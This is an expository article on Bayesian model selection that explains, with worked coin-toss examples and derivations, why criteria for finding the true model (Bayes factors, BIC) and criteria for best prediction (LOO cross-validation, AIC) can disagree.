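# Choosing the true model and choosing the best predictor: why the two criteria can disagree in Bayesian learning

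## Two goals for choosing a model, and the terms needed to compare them

In statistics, model selection means choosing among candidate descriptions of the same data. People do this for two reasons. A geneticist who asks whether two genes sit on the same chromosome wants the description that matches how the data arose. A shop owner forecasting next month's sales wants good forecasts and has little reason to care whether the formula behind them is the true one. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) call these goals inference and prediction in *Model Selection Techniques*.

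Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and updates that distribution as data come in. It has a standard score for each goal. The Bayes factor, used to look for the true model, compares how probable the data are under each candidate model. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) leaves out one observation at a time and measures how well each model predicts it from the others. People use it to look for the best predictor. The two scores often agree, but they can disagree even on a data set small enough to check with a calculator.

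### One hundred tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads in 60 of 100 tosses. In one model, the coin is fair, so each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads. In the other, the probability of heads, θ, is unknown, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the tosses.

For the Bayes factor we need the probability of 60 heads under each model. The fair coin gives

$$\binom{100}{60}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{100} = 0.01084.$$

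For the unknown bias, we average the probability of 60 heads over all values of θ. With a uniform prior, this average is the same for every possible count, as *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) notes. There are 101 possible counts, from 0 to 100, so each has probability 1/101 = 0.00990. The Bayes factor in favour of the fair coin is therefore 0.01084 / 0.00990 = 1.095.

LOO needs a forecast for each toss from the other 99. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, give the formula for this pair of models. Under the fair coin every forecast is 1/2, and the logarithms of 100 such forecasts add up to

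$$100 \ln \tfrac12 = -69.31.$$

Under the unknown bias, hiding a head leaves 59 heads and 40 tails, from which the model gives the hidden head probability 60/101. Hiding a tail leaves 60 heads and 39 tails, and the hidden tail gets probability 40/101. The total is

$$60 \ln \tfrac{60}{101} + 40 \ln \tfrac{40}{101} = -31.25 - 37.05 = -68.30.$$

Numbers closer to zero mean better forecasts. LOO therefore favours the unknown bias, by 1.02 natural-log units.

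Both margins are tiny. Someone who began with even odds between the models would end up 52% confident in the fair coin. The LOO gap of 1.02 has a standard error of about 2.0, computed in the usual way from the spread of the 100 individual differences. That standard error may itself be unreliable, because *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025) lists small data sets and very similar predictions among the conditions that can make it poorly calibrated.

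The split persists with more tosses. Lopes and Polson (2018), in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, reproduce a table by Edwards, Lindman and Savage of four experiments, each with just enough heads for a classical test to reject fairness at the 5% level. Our coin example is one of the four. The last column below adds the LOO gap, calculated as above.

| Tosses | Heads | Bayes factor for the fair coin | LOO lead of the unknown bias |
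|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 400 | 220 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 5,098 | 11.7 | 0.92 |

At 50 tosses, both scores are better for the model with unknown bias. By 10,000 tosses, the Bayes factor is nearly 12 to 1 in favour of the fair-coin model, but the LOO gap has hardly changed.

### Where the two families of criteria came from

The Bayes factor grew out of attempts to test general laws. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, set out his significance tests in papers of 1935 and 1936 and in his 1939 book *Theory of Probability*. He put half the prior probability on a constant being exactly zero and spread the other half over a range of values. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea back to Jeffreys's earlier work with Dorothy Wrinch. They also point out that the biologist Haldane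 did much the same calculation in 1932, for a plant-breeding problem with 160 "cross-overs" among 400 seedlings. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz published the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which belongs with the Bayes factor because it approximates the marginal likelihood for large samples. The predictive criteria have separate origins. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion of 1973 (AIC) estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data, and Mervyn Stone's 1974 paper on cross-validation dealt with choosing and assessing statistical predictions. Stone showed in 1977 that leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC agree in large samples. Both information criteria start from minus twice the maximised log likelihood; AIC then adds 2 for each parameter and BIC adds log n. Lower scores are better. For the 60 heads in 100 tosses, the fair coin scores 138.63 on both criteria, while the unknown bias scores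 136.60 on AIC and 139.21 on BIC. The unknown bias is therefore better on AIC and the fair coin is better on BIC, the same split as before.

### Models, forecasts and losses

A *model* is a family of probability distributions for the data, indexed by parameters. A Bayesian model also has a *prior*, a probability distribution over the parameters before the data arrive. The fair-coin model contains only one distribution, so there is nothing to estimate. The unknown-bias model has one parameter, θ, with a uniform prior. The two models are *nested* because setting θ = 1/2 in the second gives the first.

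Data turn the prior into a *posterior* distribution. After 60 heads and 40 tails the posterior for θ is a bell-shaped curve centred just below 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. To forecast the next toss, a Bayesian averages over this curve. The result is the *posterior predictive distribution*,

$$p(x \mid x^n) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x^n)\, d\theta,$$

where $x^n$ stands for the n observations so far. For the next toss of our coin it gives heads a probability of 61/102, or 0.598. The fair-coin model still forecasts 0.5, and would do so after any data at all.

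The *marginal likelihood* averages over the prior instead:

$$p(x^n) = \int \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i \mid \theta)\, d\theta.$$

This is the probability that the model, prior included, gave to the data before anyone saw them. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood has a name borrowed from physics, the *free energy*. For the exact sequence of 100 tosses it is 69.31 under the fair coin and 69.41 under the unknown bias, and lower is better. (The calculation above used the count of heads, where the number of possible orderings multiplies both probabilities and cancels in the ratio.)

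How bad is a wrong forecast? The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the expected extra log loss from forecasting with a distribution p when the data come from q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If the coin is fair, the forecast of 0.598 adds an average of 0.0196 to the loss per toss, and the forecast of 0.5 adds nothing. If the coin's probability of heads is 0.6, the forecast of 0.5 adds an average of 0.0201 per toss, and the forecast of 0.598 adds almost nothing.

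The *generalisation loss* is the full expected log loss on a new observation,

$$G_n = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(X \mid x^n)\right],$$

and it equals the KL divergence plus a constant, the entropy of q, which no forecaster can avoid. The KL part alone is the *generalisation error*. Nobody can compute either without knowing the truth, which is why LOO exists: its total, divided by n with the sign changed, estimates $G_n$.

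Free energy and generalisation loss have a close relation. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, states it as

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}] - \mathbb{E}[F_n],$$

where $F_n$ is the free energy after n observations. In words, the average generalisation loss is the average rise in free energy when one more observation comes in. Free energy therefore totals the losses of all the forecasts from the very first toss onwards, including the ones made with hardly any data. After a single head, the unknown-bias model gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, which is a poor forecast for a coin anywhere near fair. That forecast counts in full towards the Bayes factor. LOO has nothing like it, because each of its forecasts rests on 99 tosses. So although one quantity is the step-by-step increase of the other, the model with the lowest free energy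 need not have the lowest generalisation loss, as Watanabe also observes.

### Which model counts as true

When models are nested, more than one can contain the distribution that generated the data. If the coin is fair, both models contain it, because the unknown-bias model allows θ = 1/2. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2018) follows the convention of calling only the smallest such model "true". The true model is therefore the fair-coin model when θ = 1/2, and the unknown-bias model when θ is 0.6 or even 0.500001. Without the restriction to the smallest model, the exercise would be pointless, because one could always be right by choosing the largest family.

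Sometimes no candidate is true. For example, if a coin's tosses depend on one another, so that heads tend to follow heads, neither family contains the true model. Statisticians call such a set of candidates *misspecified*.

A true model can also forecast worse than a false one. Suppose a coin with θ = 0.51 is tossed 100 times. The unknown-bias model is true, but it has to estimate θ from the data. Arlot and Celisse give the expected error from such estimation as about 1/(2n) for each parameter, which is 0.005 here. The false fair-coin model has an error of only 0.0002 per toss, so on average it forecasts better, with an expected error about 25 times smaller. The two errors are equal at around 2,500 tosses, and beyond that the true model forecasts better.

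Ding and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation. They generated time series in which each value depended on the previous ten, then fitted autoregressive models, which forecast each value from the k values before it, for k from 1 to 15. The model with the correct order, k = 10, forecast best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but not with 100 or 500.

### Three guarantees, and what each holds fixed

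A *selection rule* takes data and returns one of the candidate models. Two examples are "pick the model with the larger marginal likelihood" and "pick the model with the better LOO score". Theorists judge such rules by how they behave as the number of observations, n, grows, and they often use three properties to do so. Below, $\hat m_n$ is the model that the rule selects from n observations, $m_0$ is the true model, and $\ell_n(m)$ is the generalisation error of model m after fitting it to those observations.

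**Selection consistency** concerns finding the true model:

$$\Pr(\hat m_n = m_0) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

With enough data, the rule is almost certain to select the true model. In the coin example, it selects the fair-coin model if θ = 1/2 and the unknown-bias model otherwise. Choosing by the Bayes factor has this property here, but choosing by LOO does not, because when the coin is fair, LOO picks the unknown-bias model in a share of samples that never shrinks to zero as the data grow. Gronau and Wagenmakers regard this as a serious limitation of LOO. In their reply, *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) call it "a known and essentially unimportant property of the method".

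**Asymptotic efficiency** concerns forecasts, and makes sense whether or not any candidate is true:

$$\frac{\ell_n(\hat m_n)}{\min_m \ell_n(m)} \to 1 \quad \text{in probability, as } n \to \infty.$$

In the long run, the selected model has practically the same error as the best candidate at that sample size. The definition uses the generalisation error, with the unavoidable part of the loss already taken out, and this makes it much harder to satisfy. Ding and colleagues illustrate the point with a series that really depends on its last two values. A model that uses three values has, in the limit, the same total squared error as one that uses two, since the noise swamps everything else. Once they subtract the noise, the smaller model's error is only two thirds of the larger one's. (An exactly fair coin is too simple for this ratio, because the fair-coin model has no error at all and the denominator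 is zero.)

The **minimax rate** also concerns forecasts, but it looks at the worst case. Take a whole class $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible truths, and let $\hat p$ range over every conceivable way of turning n observations into a forecast. The minimax risk is

$$R_n = \inf_{\hat p}\, \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\, \mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \hat p)\right],$$

and the minimax rate is the speed at which $R_n$ falls as n grows. A selection rule is *minimax-rate optimal* if its own worst-case expected error,

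$$\sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ell_n(\hat m_n)\right],$$

falls at that same speed, give or take a constant factor. Put plainly, even the truth that is hardest for the rule costs it no more than a fixed multiple of what the best possible method would suffer in its own worst case. For the coin, with every θ between 0 and 1 allowed, the minimax rate is 1/n. (In regression, theorists usually state the same definition with squared error in place of KL divergence.)

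These guarantees differ in whether they fix the truth or the sample size n first. Selection consistency and asymptotic efficiency fix the truth and then let n grow. The sample size needed to get close to the limit can be arbitrarily large and can depend on the truth. The minimax criterion fixes n first and then considers the worst truth for that n, which can change as n changes.

Suppose the coin has θ = 0.51 and the observed proportion of heads is exactly 0.51. The Bayes factor favours the fair coin until about 24,000 tosses, then switches to the true model. If θ and the observed proportion are both 0.501, the switch comes at about 3.7 million tosses. Both cases satisfy selection consistency, which only requires that the switch eventually happen for each fixed θ. But no sample size is large enough for every bias, because at any n the Bayes factor will usually still select the wrong model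 for coins close enough to fair. The worst-case calculation uses whichever of those coins makes the forecasts worst.

Ding and colleagues describe asymptotic efficiency as a more optimistic and, in some sense, weaker requirement than minimax-rate optimality. Whether a rule can both find the true model and predict well depends on which of these two predictive guarantees is required. Some rules are both selection consistent and asymptotically efficient, but Yuhong Yang proved in 2005, for regression, that no rule can be both selection consistent and minimax-rate optimal.

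## Deciding whether the aim is the true model or the best predictions

Because of Yang's theorem, an analyst may have to decide whether finding the true model or making the best predictions matters more. That choice depends on what the analysis is for and cannot be determined from the data.

### Does Y depend on X, or what will Y be tomorrow?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new drug affects recovery at all. One model fixes the drug's effect at exactly zero, and the other allows an effect of any size in either direction. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* and add that medical researchers normally take the no-effect model seriously, often because they believe a given treatment is more likely than not to do nothing.

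A health service planning its staffing wants to know how many people will see a doctor about flu next week. One method that Dubova and colleagues mention predicts this from the latest count alone. It leaves out infection, immunity and the weather, so it doesn't describe how flu spreads, but the health service can still use it if its errors are small enough.

One way to tell which aim applies is to ask whether it would still matter which of two models is right if their forecasts were practically the same. It would matter to a pharmacologist, because even a tiny effect means that the drug does something in the body, but it would not matter to the health service.

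A question that sounds like yes-or-no may really be about the size of an effect. In 1973 the economist Isaac Ehrlich studied whether greater punishments reduce crime, using 47 observations and 15 explanatory variables. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, used the study to show that different defensible models can lead to different answers. Gelman and Rubin (1995), in *Avoiding Model Selection in Bayesian Social Research*, replied that what matters there is the size of each coefficient and the uncertainty around it. With 100,000 observations, they say, anyone would keep all 15 variables. On that reading, Ehrlich's question is how much punishment reduces crime, and the analyst need not choose a model to answer it.

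Asking whether one variable depends on another is also incomplete until the analyst names the other variables in the model. Dubova and colleagues describe an analysis of LEGO sets that relates price to the minimum age printed on the box. Sets for older children appear more expensive, cheaper or no different in price, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces.

### Is the truth among the candidates?

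In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations, which statisticians label with a script M, which stands for the set of candidate models.

In the *M-closed* situation, one of the candidate models is true and the analyst doesn't know which, so the analyst can literally report the probability that a model is true. Simulations are the clearest examples. Raftery repeated an experiment by David Freedman, who filled 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, then treated the last column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible predictors. The true model is the one with no predictors. Raftery fitted all 50, kept the 21 that passed a loose significance test and fitted those again. Fourteen of the 21 were then significant at the 5% level, although all of them were noise. Outside simulations, the geneticist's question about two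 genes comes close to being M-closed, since the genes either share a chromosome or do not.

In the *M-complete* situation, the analyst can write down a model they believe is true, but uses simpler candidates because the full model is too hard to compute or explain. The chemical master equation, for example, describes how the probabilities of molecule counts change in a reacting mixture. Solving it can take so much computing that, as Dubova and colleagues report, one team trained a neural network to approximate the solutions. Someone who trusts the equation can say which substitute comes closest to it and use it to calculate the expected loss from each. They cannot sensibly give a substitute a 90% probability of being true, because they already believe it is false.

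In the *M-open* situation, nobody can write down the true model. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2018) compares two models of the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One forecasts each character from the character before it, and the other uses the previous two. Wilde did not draw his letters at random from either model, and no one knows a distribution from which he did. Van Erven and colleagues can only say which model forecasts better. The one-character model does so for about the first 100,000 characters, and the two-character model does so afterwards. Such comparisons require a record of forecasts, but no prior probability that either model is true.

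These labels describe what the analyst knows, so the same data can fall under different labels. The 100 tosses in the previous section are M-closed for an analyst who drew the coin from a bag of fair and bent coins, but they may be M-open for one who suspects that the person tossing it has a trick.

### Predictive accuracy as a goal of science

Forster and Sober (1994) argued that scientists can have a reason to prefer a simple model even if no candidate is true, or nobody can tell whether one is. Philosophers had long held that data alone cannot determine which curve to draw through a set of points, so simplicity, background theory or prior probabilities had to decide. Forster and Sober argued that Akaike's result changes this, because it lets a scientist estimate a curve's predictive accuracy from the data in hand. The scientist can then choose a straight line over a more flexible curve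 because its estimated accuracy is higher, without claiming that the relation is straight.

Forster and Sober also used the result to argue against Bayesians. The family of all parabolas includes every straight line, if a straight line counts as a parabola with zero curvature. If the truth is in the straight-line family, it is then also in the parabola family, so the straight-line family can never be more probable, whatever the data. It can easily be more accurate, though, so preferring it makes sense as a judgement about accuracy but not about probability.

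Bayesians can answer by comparing straight lines with parabolas whose curvature is not zero. Those two sets do not overlap, so either can be more probable. But this changes the question to whether the curvature is exactly zero, and it needs a prior that gives that one value positive probability. In *Bayes not Bust!*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2007) defend a different Bayesian account of simplicity, in which the best theory gives the shortest message that states the theory and then the data. Prior probabilities set the length of the first part, so they account for the preference for simplicity that Forster and Sober wanted to explain with Akaike's estimate.

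*Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (Sober, 2002) connects predictive accuracy with instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction. Scientists often keep using models they know are false, which would be strange if they wanted only truth. For example, the fair-coin model is false for a slightly bent coin, yet it gives better forecasts for 100 tosses. In later work cited by van Erven and colleagues, Sober suggested that AIC suits prediction and BIC suits "truth hunting", and that perhaps no procedure combines the best of both. On this view, AIC can favour the unknown bias and BIC the fair coin without contradiction, because the two scores have different purposes.

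### What a Bayesian can mean by using AIC or BIC

One can also treat both scores as answers to the same question, starting from different priors. Kieseppä (2001), in *Statistical Model Selection Criteria and Bayesianism*, describes how Bayesian statisticians usually justify AIC, BIC and similar criteria, and contrasts this with a newer proposal. In the usual justification, a criterion is used in place of a comparison of the models' posterior probabilities, and the size of its penalty reflects how informative the prior is.

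A simple case shows what this commits a Bayesian to. Take n measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The small model fixes the mean at zero. The large model gives it a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If z is the observed average divided by its standard error, the Bayes factor B in favour of the large model satisfies

$$2\ln B = z^2\,\frac{n\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2} - \ln(1+n\tau^2).$$

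With τ = 1, the prior carries as much information as a single measurement, and for large n the right-hand side is close to z² − ln n, which is the BIC comparison.

AIC selects the large model whenever z² is above 2. The Bayes factor has the same cut-off when τ is about 2/√n, or twice the standard error. This gives a prior standard deviation of 0.2 with 100 measurements and 0.02 with 10,000. So a Bayesian who always follows AIC, and uses it to judge which model is true, must expect smaller effects simply because the study is larger. That might be reasonable if the researchers chose the sample size to suit the effect they expected. Otherwise the prior is hard to defend as a belief about the world, and the Bayesian would do better to treat AIC as an estimate of forecasting loss.

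### If every model is wrong, does consistency matter?

Kenneth Burnham and David Anderson, who work on wildlife populations, reject the search for a true model. In their handbook *Model Selection and Multimodel Inference*, they argue that biological data reflect many influences, a few large and most small, and that a larger sample reveals more of the small ones. In their view no candidate model is ever true, so selection consistency, which guarantees finding the true model only when it is among the candidates, never applies. They recommend AIC instead. People usually summarize this position with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

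Van Erven and colleagues strongly disagree. Scientists often want to know whether an outcome depends on some variable, and in real life some variables are completely irrelevant. When that is the goal, selection consistency matters, and AIC and LOO lack it.

This is a good reply, but it assumes more than that the variable is irrelevant. Suppose Y is the square of X₁ plus noise, where X₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and X₂ is the square of X₁ plus separate noise. Once X₁ is known, X₂ adds nothing to a forecast of Y. But an analyst who fits only straight-line relations will find X₁ useless and X₂ helpful, and with enough data BIC will include X₂. Consistency gives the right answer about X₂ only if the models are right about how Y depends on X₁.

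An effect of exactly zero is also more plausible in some fields than in others. Genes on different chromosomes, for example, pass to offspring independently. Gelman and Rubin argue that in social science a realistic prior gives no positive probability to an effect of exactly zero. If they are right, a social scientist can conclude that an effect isn't exactly zero before seeing any data.

### Can anyone choose a model without stating a purpose?

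Gelman and Rubin made that argument in a published exchange with Raftery about a table of 113,556 men in 16 countries. The table classifies each man's occupation, and his father's, as white-collar, blue-collar or farm. Under the quasi-symmetry model, movement between these groups follows the same kind of pattern in every country, although the amount can vary. The saturated model has enough parameters to reproduce every cell of the table exactly.

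Quasi-symmetry has 16 fewer parameters than the saturated model. Its *deviance*, which is twice the difference between the two models' log likelihoods, is 150, and a standard significance test rejects it overwhelmingly. The BIC penalty is ln(113,556), or 11.64, per parameter, so quasi-symmetry's penalty is 186 lower and its BIC is better by 36. The AIC penalty is only 2 per parameter, so quasi-symmetry's penalty is just 32 lower and the saturated model's AIC is better by 118.

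The sociologists David Grusky and Robert Hauser had kept the quasi-symmetry model even though a significance test rejected it. The model explained 99.7% of the deviance left by a model in which fathers' and sons' occupations are unrelated, and it made theoretical sense. Raftery thought their choice was sensible, but he was not satisfied with how others defended such choices, which was to separate statistical significance from practical importance. He argued that most conflicts between tests and judgement were caused by problems with P-values, and that properly calibrated evidence would rarely conflict with good judgement.

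Gelman and Rubin replied that Raftery "promises the impossible", because no one can tell whether a model is adequate without knowing what it is for. For broad predictions about all 16 countries, chance variation is much larger than the errors of quasi-symmetry, so the simpler model will do. A sociologist who studies how particular countries depart from the common pattern is studying those errors, and needs a larger model. In either case, a researcher can use quasi-symmetry while admitting that it does not fit. Gelman and Rubin also denied that a better BIC implies better forecasts of new data. They expected the saturated model to predict slightly better, as measured by squared error.

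Their simplest example has 100,000 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.01. That average is 3.16 standard errors from zero, and the P-value is 0.0016. BIC nevertheless gives a probability of 0.68 that the true mean is exactly zero. With a spread-out prior that puts no extra probability on exactly zero, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.004 to 0.016.

If the true mean is 0.01, forecasting with zero adds 0.00005 to the expected loss per measurement, while estimating the mean adds about 0.000005. The first addition is ten times larger, but both are tiny compared with the unavoidable loss of about 1.42, so someone forecasting a single measurement can use either model. A physicist whose theory requires a mean of exactly zero still needs to know which model is true.

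Gelman and Rubin are right that neither BIC nor AIC can show that a model is adequate for every use. But for someone who thinks the smaller model might be exactly true, Raftery's calculation roughly indicates which model is more probable. His rejoinder is titled *Model Selection is Unavoidable in Social Research*.

Gelman and Rubin preferred to fit a realistic model and check it. The analyst simulates new data sets from the fitted model and sees whether they resemble the real one in the ways that matter for the study. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, later made this a general account of Bayesian work, in which the analyst works out what a model implies and tests it. This kind of check can show that every candidate model is inadequate, which ranking them cannot.

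### Is a simpler model still worth having?

AIC and BIC penalize models for having more parameters, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to the range of data a model can fit. Dubova and colleagues separate two kinds of simplicity. A model can be simple because it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms, or because it is compatible with few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical parts but makes extremely precise predictions, whereas one nonlinear formula with a single adjustable parameter can trace almost any shape, including the outline of an elephant.

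Good forecasting does not require a simple model either. In an example that Dubova and colleagues reproduce, the data come from a polynomial of degree 3. Fitted polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well, while one of degree 20 predicts badly. The degree-1,000 polynomial has hundreds of terms that the true polynomial lacks, so its good predictions are little evidence of how the data arose. Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, argues that scientific progress no longer depends on simple theories, and cites AlphaFold, a machine-learning system that predicts protein shapes.

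Dubova and colleagues are more cautious. They find little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than models with a few important variables. They also describe a project that pursued both aims in turn. Psychologists fitted a complex machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions, which showed how much of people's choices could be predicted. They then used the model to improve simpler theories that offered an explanation of how people make such decisions.

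### Questions to answer before computing a score

An analyst can avoid much of this trouble by writing down answers to a few questions before computing any score.

1. What sentence should the analysis end with? "The drug has no effect" and "expect 400 flu visits next week" call for different methods. "The drug shortens illness by one to three days" may call for an estimate and no selection at all.
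2. Could the smaller model be exactly true? A known mechanism, such as the inheritance of separate chromosomes, is a good reason to think so. If the effect is merely likely to be small, how large would it have to be before it mattered?
3. Is the truth on the list of candidates? If the analyst is sure it isn't, the report should not give the probability that one of them is true.
4. If the question is about dependence, which other variables does the comparison hold fixed?
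5. If the aim is to forecast, what is the target, what will the forecaster know at the time, and what does an error cost? Van Erven and colleagues point out that LOO may require a forecast of today's rain from data that include tomorrow's weather. A working weather program may have no way to produce one.
6. Why is each candidate on the list? *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* argues that an analyst should compare only models that they have some reason to consider apart from the current data. The coin shows why. After seeing 60 heads in 100 tosses, someone could propose a model in which θ is exactly 0.6. It has no free parameters, so it scores 134.60 on both AIC and BIC and beats the fair coin and the unknown bias on each. Its only support is the data that suggested it.

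## Choosing the true model: marginal likelihood, Bayes factors and BIC

An analyst who wants the true model, and has reason to think it is among the candidates, usually compares marginal likelihoods. These are integrals that are often hard to compute, so BIC approximates them using the maximised log likelihood and the number of parameters, which any fitting program reports. The derivation shows what BIC leaves out and leads to a short proof that the method eventually finds the true model.

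### From the marginal likelihood to BIC

Take a model with d parameters. Write ℓ(θ) for the log likelihood of all n observations and $\hat\theta$ for the parameter value that maximises it. In this notation, the marginal likelihood is

$$p(x^n) = \int e^{\ell(\theta)}\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

With many observations, $e^{\ell(\theta)}$ has a sharp peak at $\hat\theta$ and is negligible elsewhere. Laplace's method replaces the peak with a Gaussian curve of the same height and curvature. The slope is zero at the top, so near the peak

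$$\ell(\theta) \approx \ell(\hat\theta) - \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\mathsf T} A\,(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where A is minus the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at $\hat\theta$. The prior hardly changes across such a narrow peak, so it can be treated as the constant $\pi(\hat\theta)$. That leaves a Gaussian integral with a known value:

$$p(x^n) \approx e^{\ell(\hat\theta)}\,\pi(\hat\theta)\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,(\det A)^{-1/2}.$$

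Each observation adds about the same amount of curvature. If J = A/n is the curvature per observation, then det A = nᵈ det J, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(x^n) = \ell(\hat\theta) - \frac d2\log n + \Big[\log\pi(\hat\theta) + \frac d2\log 2\pi - \frac12\log\det J\Big] + O_p(1/n).$$

The last term is an error that shrinks like 1/n. The terms in the bracket neither shrink nor grow. BIC drops them and multiplies the rest by −2. Schwarz (1978) pointed out in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* that the terms he kept "do not depend on the a priori distribution", although the bracket does. For the 60 heads in 100 tosses, the formula gives −69.60 without the bracket and −69.40 with it, and the exact log marginal likelihood is −69.41.

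The penalty of half of log n for each parameter comes from averaging the likelihood over the prior. Suppose a model has an unknown mean with a normal prior of standard deviation 1, and 100 measurements reduce the standard deviation to about 0.1. Only about a tenth of the range covered by the prior still fits the data, so the marginal likelihood is about a tenth of the maximum likelihood if the estimate is near the centre of the prior. The logarithm of a tenth is −2.30, which is −½ ln 100. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, credits the name "Occam factor" for this kind of penalty to a 1988 paper by Gull.

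This prior carries about as much information as one observation, so statisticians call it a *unit information prior*. If its centre is near $\hat\theta$, the terms in the bracket almost cancel, and Mattei notes that BIC's error then shrinks like 1/√n. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) suggests a similar way to understand BIC, as the marginal likelihood of the data that remain after about one observation is used to form a prior.

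With most other priors, BIC has a constant error that does not shrink as the sample grows. Pisano, Naiman and Priebe (2021), in *Occam Factor for Gaussian Models With Unknown Variance Structure*, calculate this constant for a broad class of models and warn that log n grows so slowly that the sample may have to be very large before the log n term dominates the constant. They also simulated samples of five-dimensional normal data, some with only 5 or 10 observations, and found that the marginal likelihood was better than a version of BIC at identifying the covariance structure. The test favoured the marginal likelihood because they drew the true parameters from the kind of prior it assumes.

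### When the approximation holds

The derivation needs several conditions:

- The number of parameters stays fixed as n grows.
- The likelihood has a single highest point, and it is not on the edge of the parameter space. An estimated variance of zero, for example, is on the edge. *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) adds that a finite number of separate peaks causes no trouble, because Laplace's method works at each of them.
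- The log likelihood curves downwards in every direction from that point, so the Fisher information matrix is invertible. Mattei names mixture models and deep neural networks among those that break this condition, and their free energy follows a different formula.
- The prior density is positive and continuous around that point, and the prior does not change with n.
- Information about every parameter grows in proportion to n.

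Independent observations from a single distribution normally meet the last condition. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) notes that Schwarz derived BIC for data of this kind, in linear models from the exponential family, and that later work extended it. For grouped data, the right value of n can be unclear. In a survey of 2,000 pupils from 40 schools, for example, it might be 2,000 or 40, because information about the effect of a school's size depends mainly on the number of schools.

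### Why the method finds the true model

Suppose a smaller model with d₀ parameters is nested in a larger one with d₁. Let Δₙ be the *fit gap*, the larger model's maximised log likelihood minus the smaller model's. It is never negative, because the larger model can copy anything the smaller one does. Subtracting one Laplace formula from the other gives the Bayes factor B in favour of the larger model:

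$$\ln B = \Delta_n - \frac{d_1-d_0}{2}\ln n + R_n,$$

where Rₙ collects the leftover terms and stays bounded in probability as n grows. Chib and Kuffner (2016), in *Bayes Factor Consistency*, call a Bayes factor consistent if it goes to infinity when the larger model is true and to zero when the smaller one is. To prove this, we compare the fit gap with the penalty in each case.

Suppose the larger model contains the true distribution q and the smaller one does not. By the law of large numbers, each model's maximised log likelihood per observation converges. The two limits differ by K, the KL divergence between q and the closest distribution in the smaller model. K is positive because the smaller model does not contain q. The gap in maximised log likelihood therefore grows like nK, while the penalty grows only like ln n, so the Bayes factor in favour of the larger model goes to infinity.

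Now suppose the smaller model is true. Both models contain q, so K is zero and the extra parameters can only fit noise. Wilks's theorem says how much noise they fit. For large n, 2Δₙ has approximately a chi-squared distribution with d₁ − d₀ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of that many squared standard normal variables. In linear regression with normal noise of known variance, Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, show that this is exact. BIC selects the larger model only if

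$$2\Delta_n > (d_1-d_0)\ln n.$$

The distribution on the left stays the same while the right-hand side grows, so the probability of this mistake goes to zero. The Bayes factor also goes to zero, because a bounded Rₙ cannot offset a growing penalty. The proof extends to any fixed number of nested models, because the sum of the probabilities of the separate mistakes still goes to zero.

For one extra parameter, BIC makes this mistake in about 3.2% of samples when n is 100, 0.24% when n is 10,000 and 0.02% when n is a million. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) shows that with a cut-off of this form, the error probability falls roughly as a power of n, here close to 1/√n. With a fixed penalty like AIC's, the error rate would level off instead.

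The argument requires the models to be nested. Chib and Kuffner point out that BIC is generally not consistent when it compares models that are not nested. If two such models are equally far from the truth but in different directions, the difference in their fit varies randomly by amounts of order √n, which is much more than ln n. BIC then cannot reliably select the smaller model.

### Evidence for the smaller model builds up slowly

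The proof also shows that the Bayes factor B grows exponentially with n when the larger model is true. When the smaller model is true, ln B falls like −½(d₁ − d₀) ln n, so the evidence for the smaller model grows only as a power of n. Pisano and colleagues prove both rates for nested exponential families, and *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) gives the same rates for several common Bayes factors in regression with a fixed number of variables.

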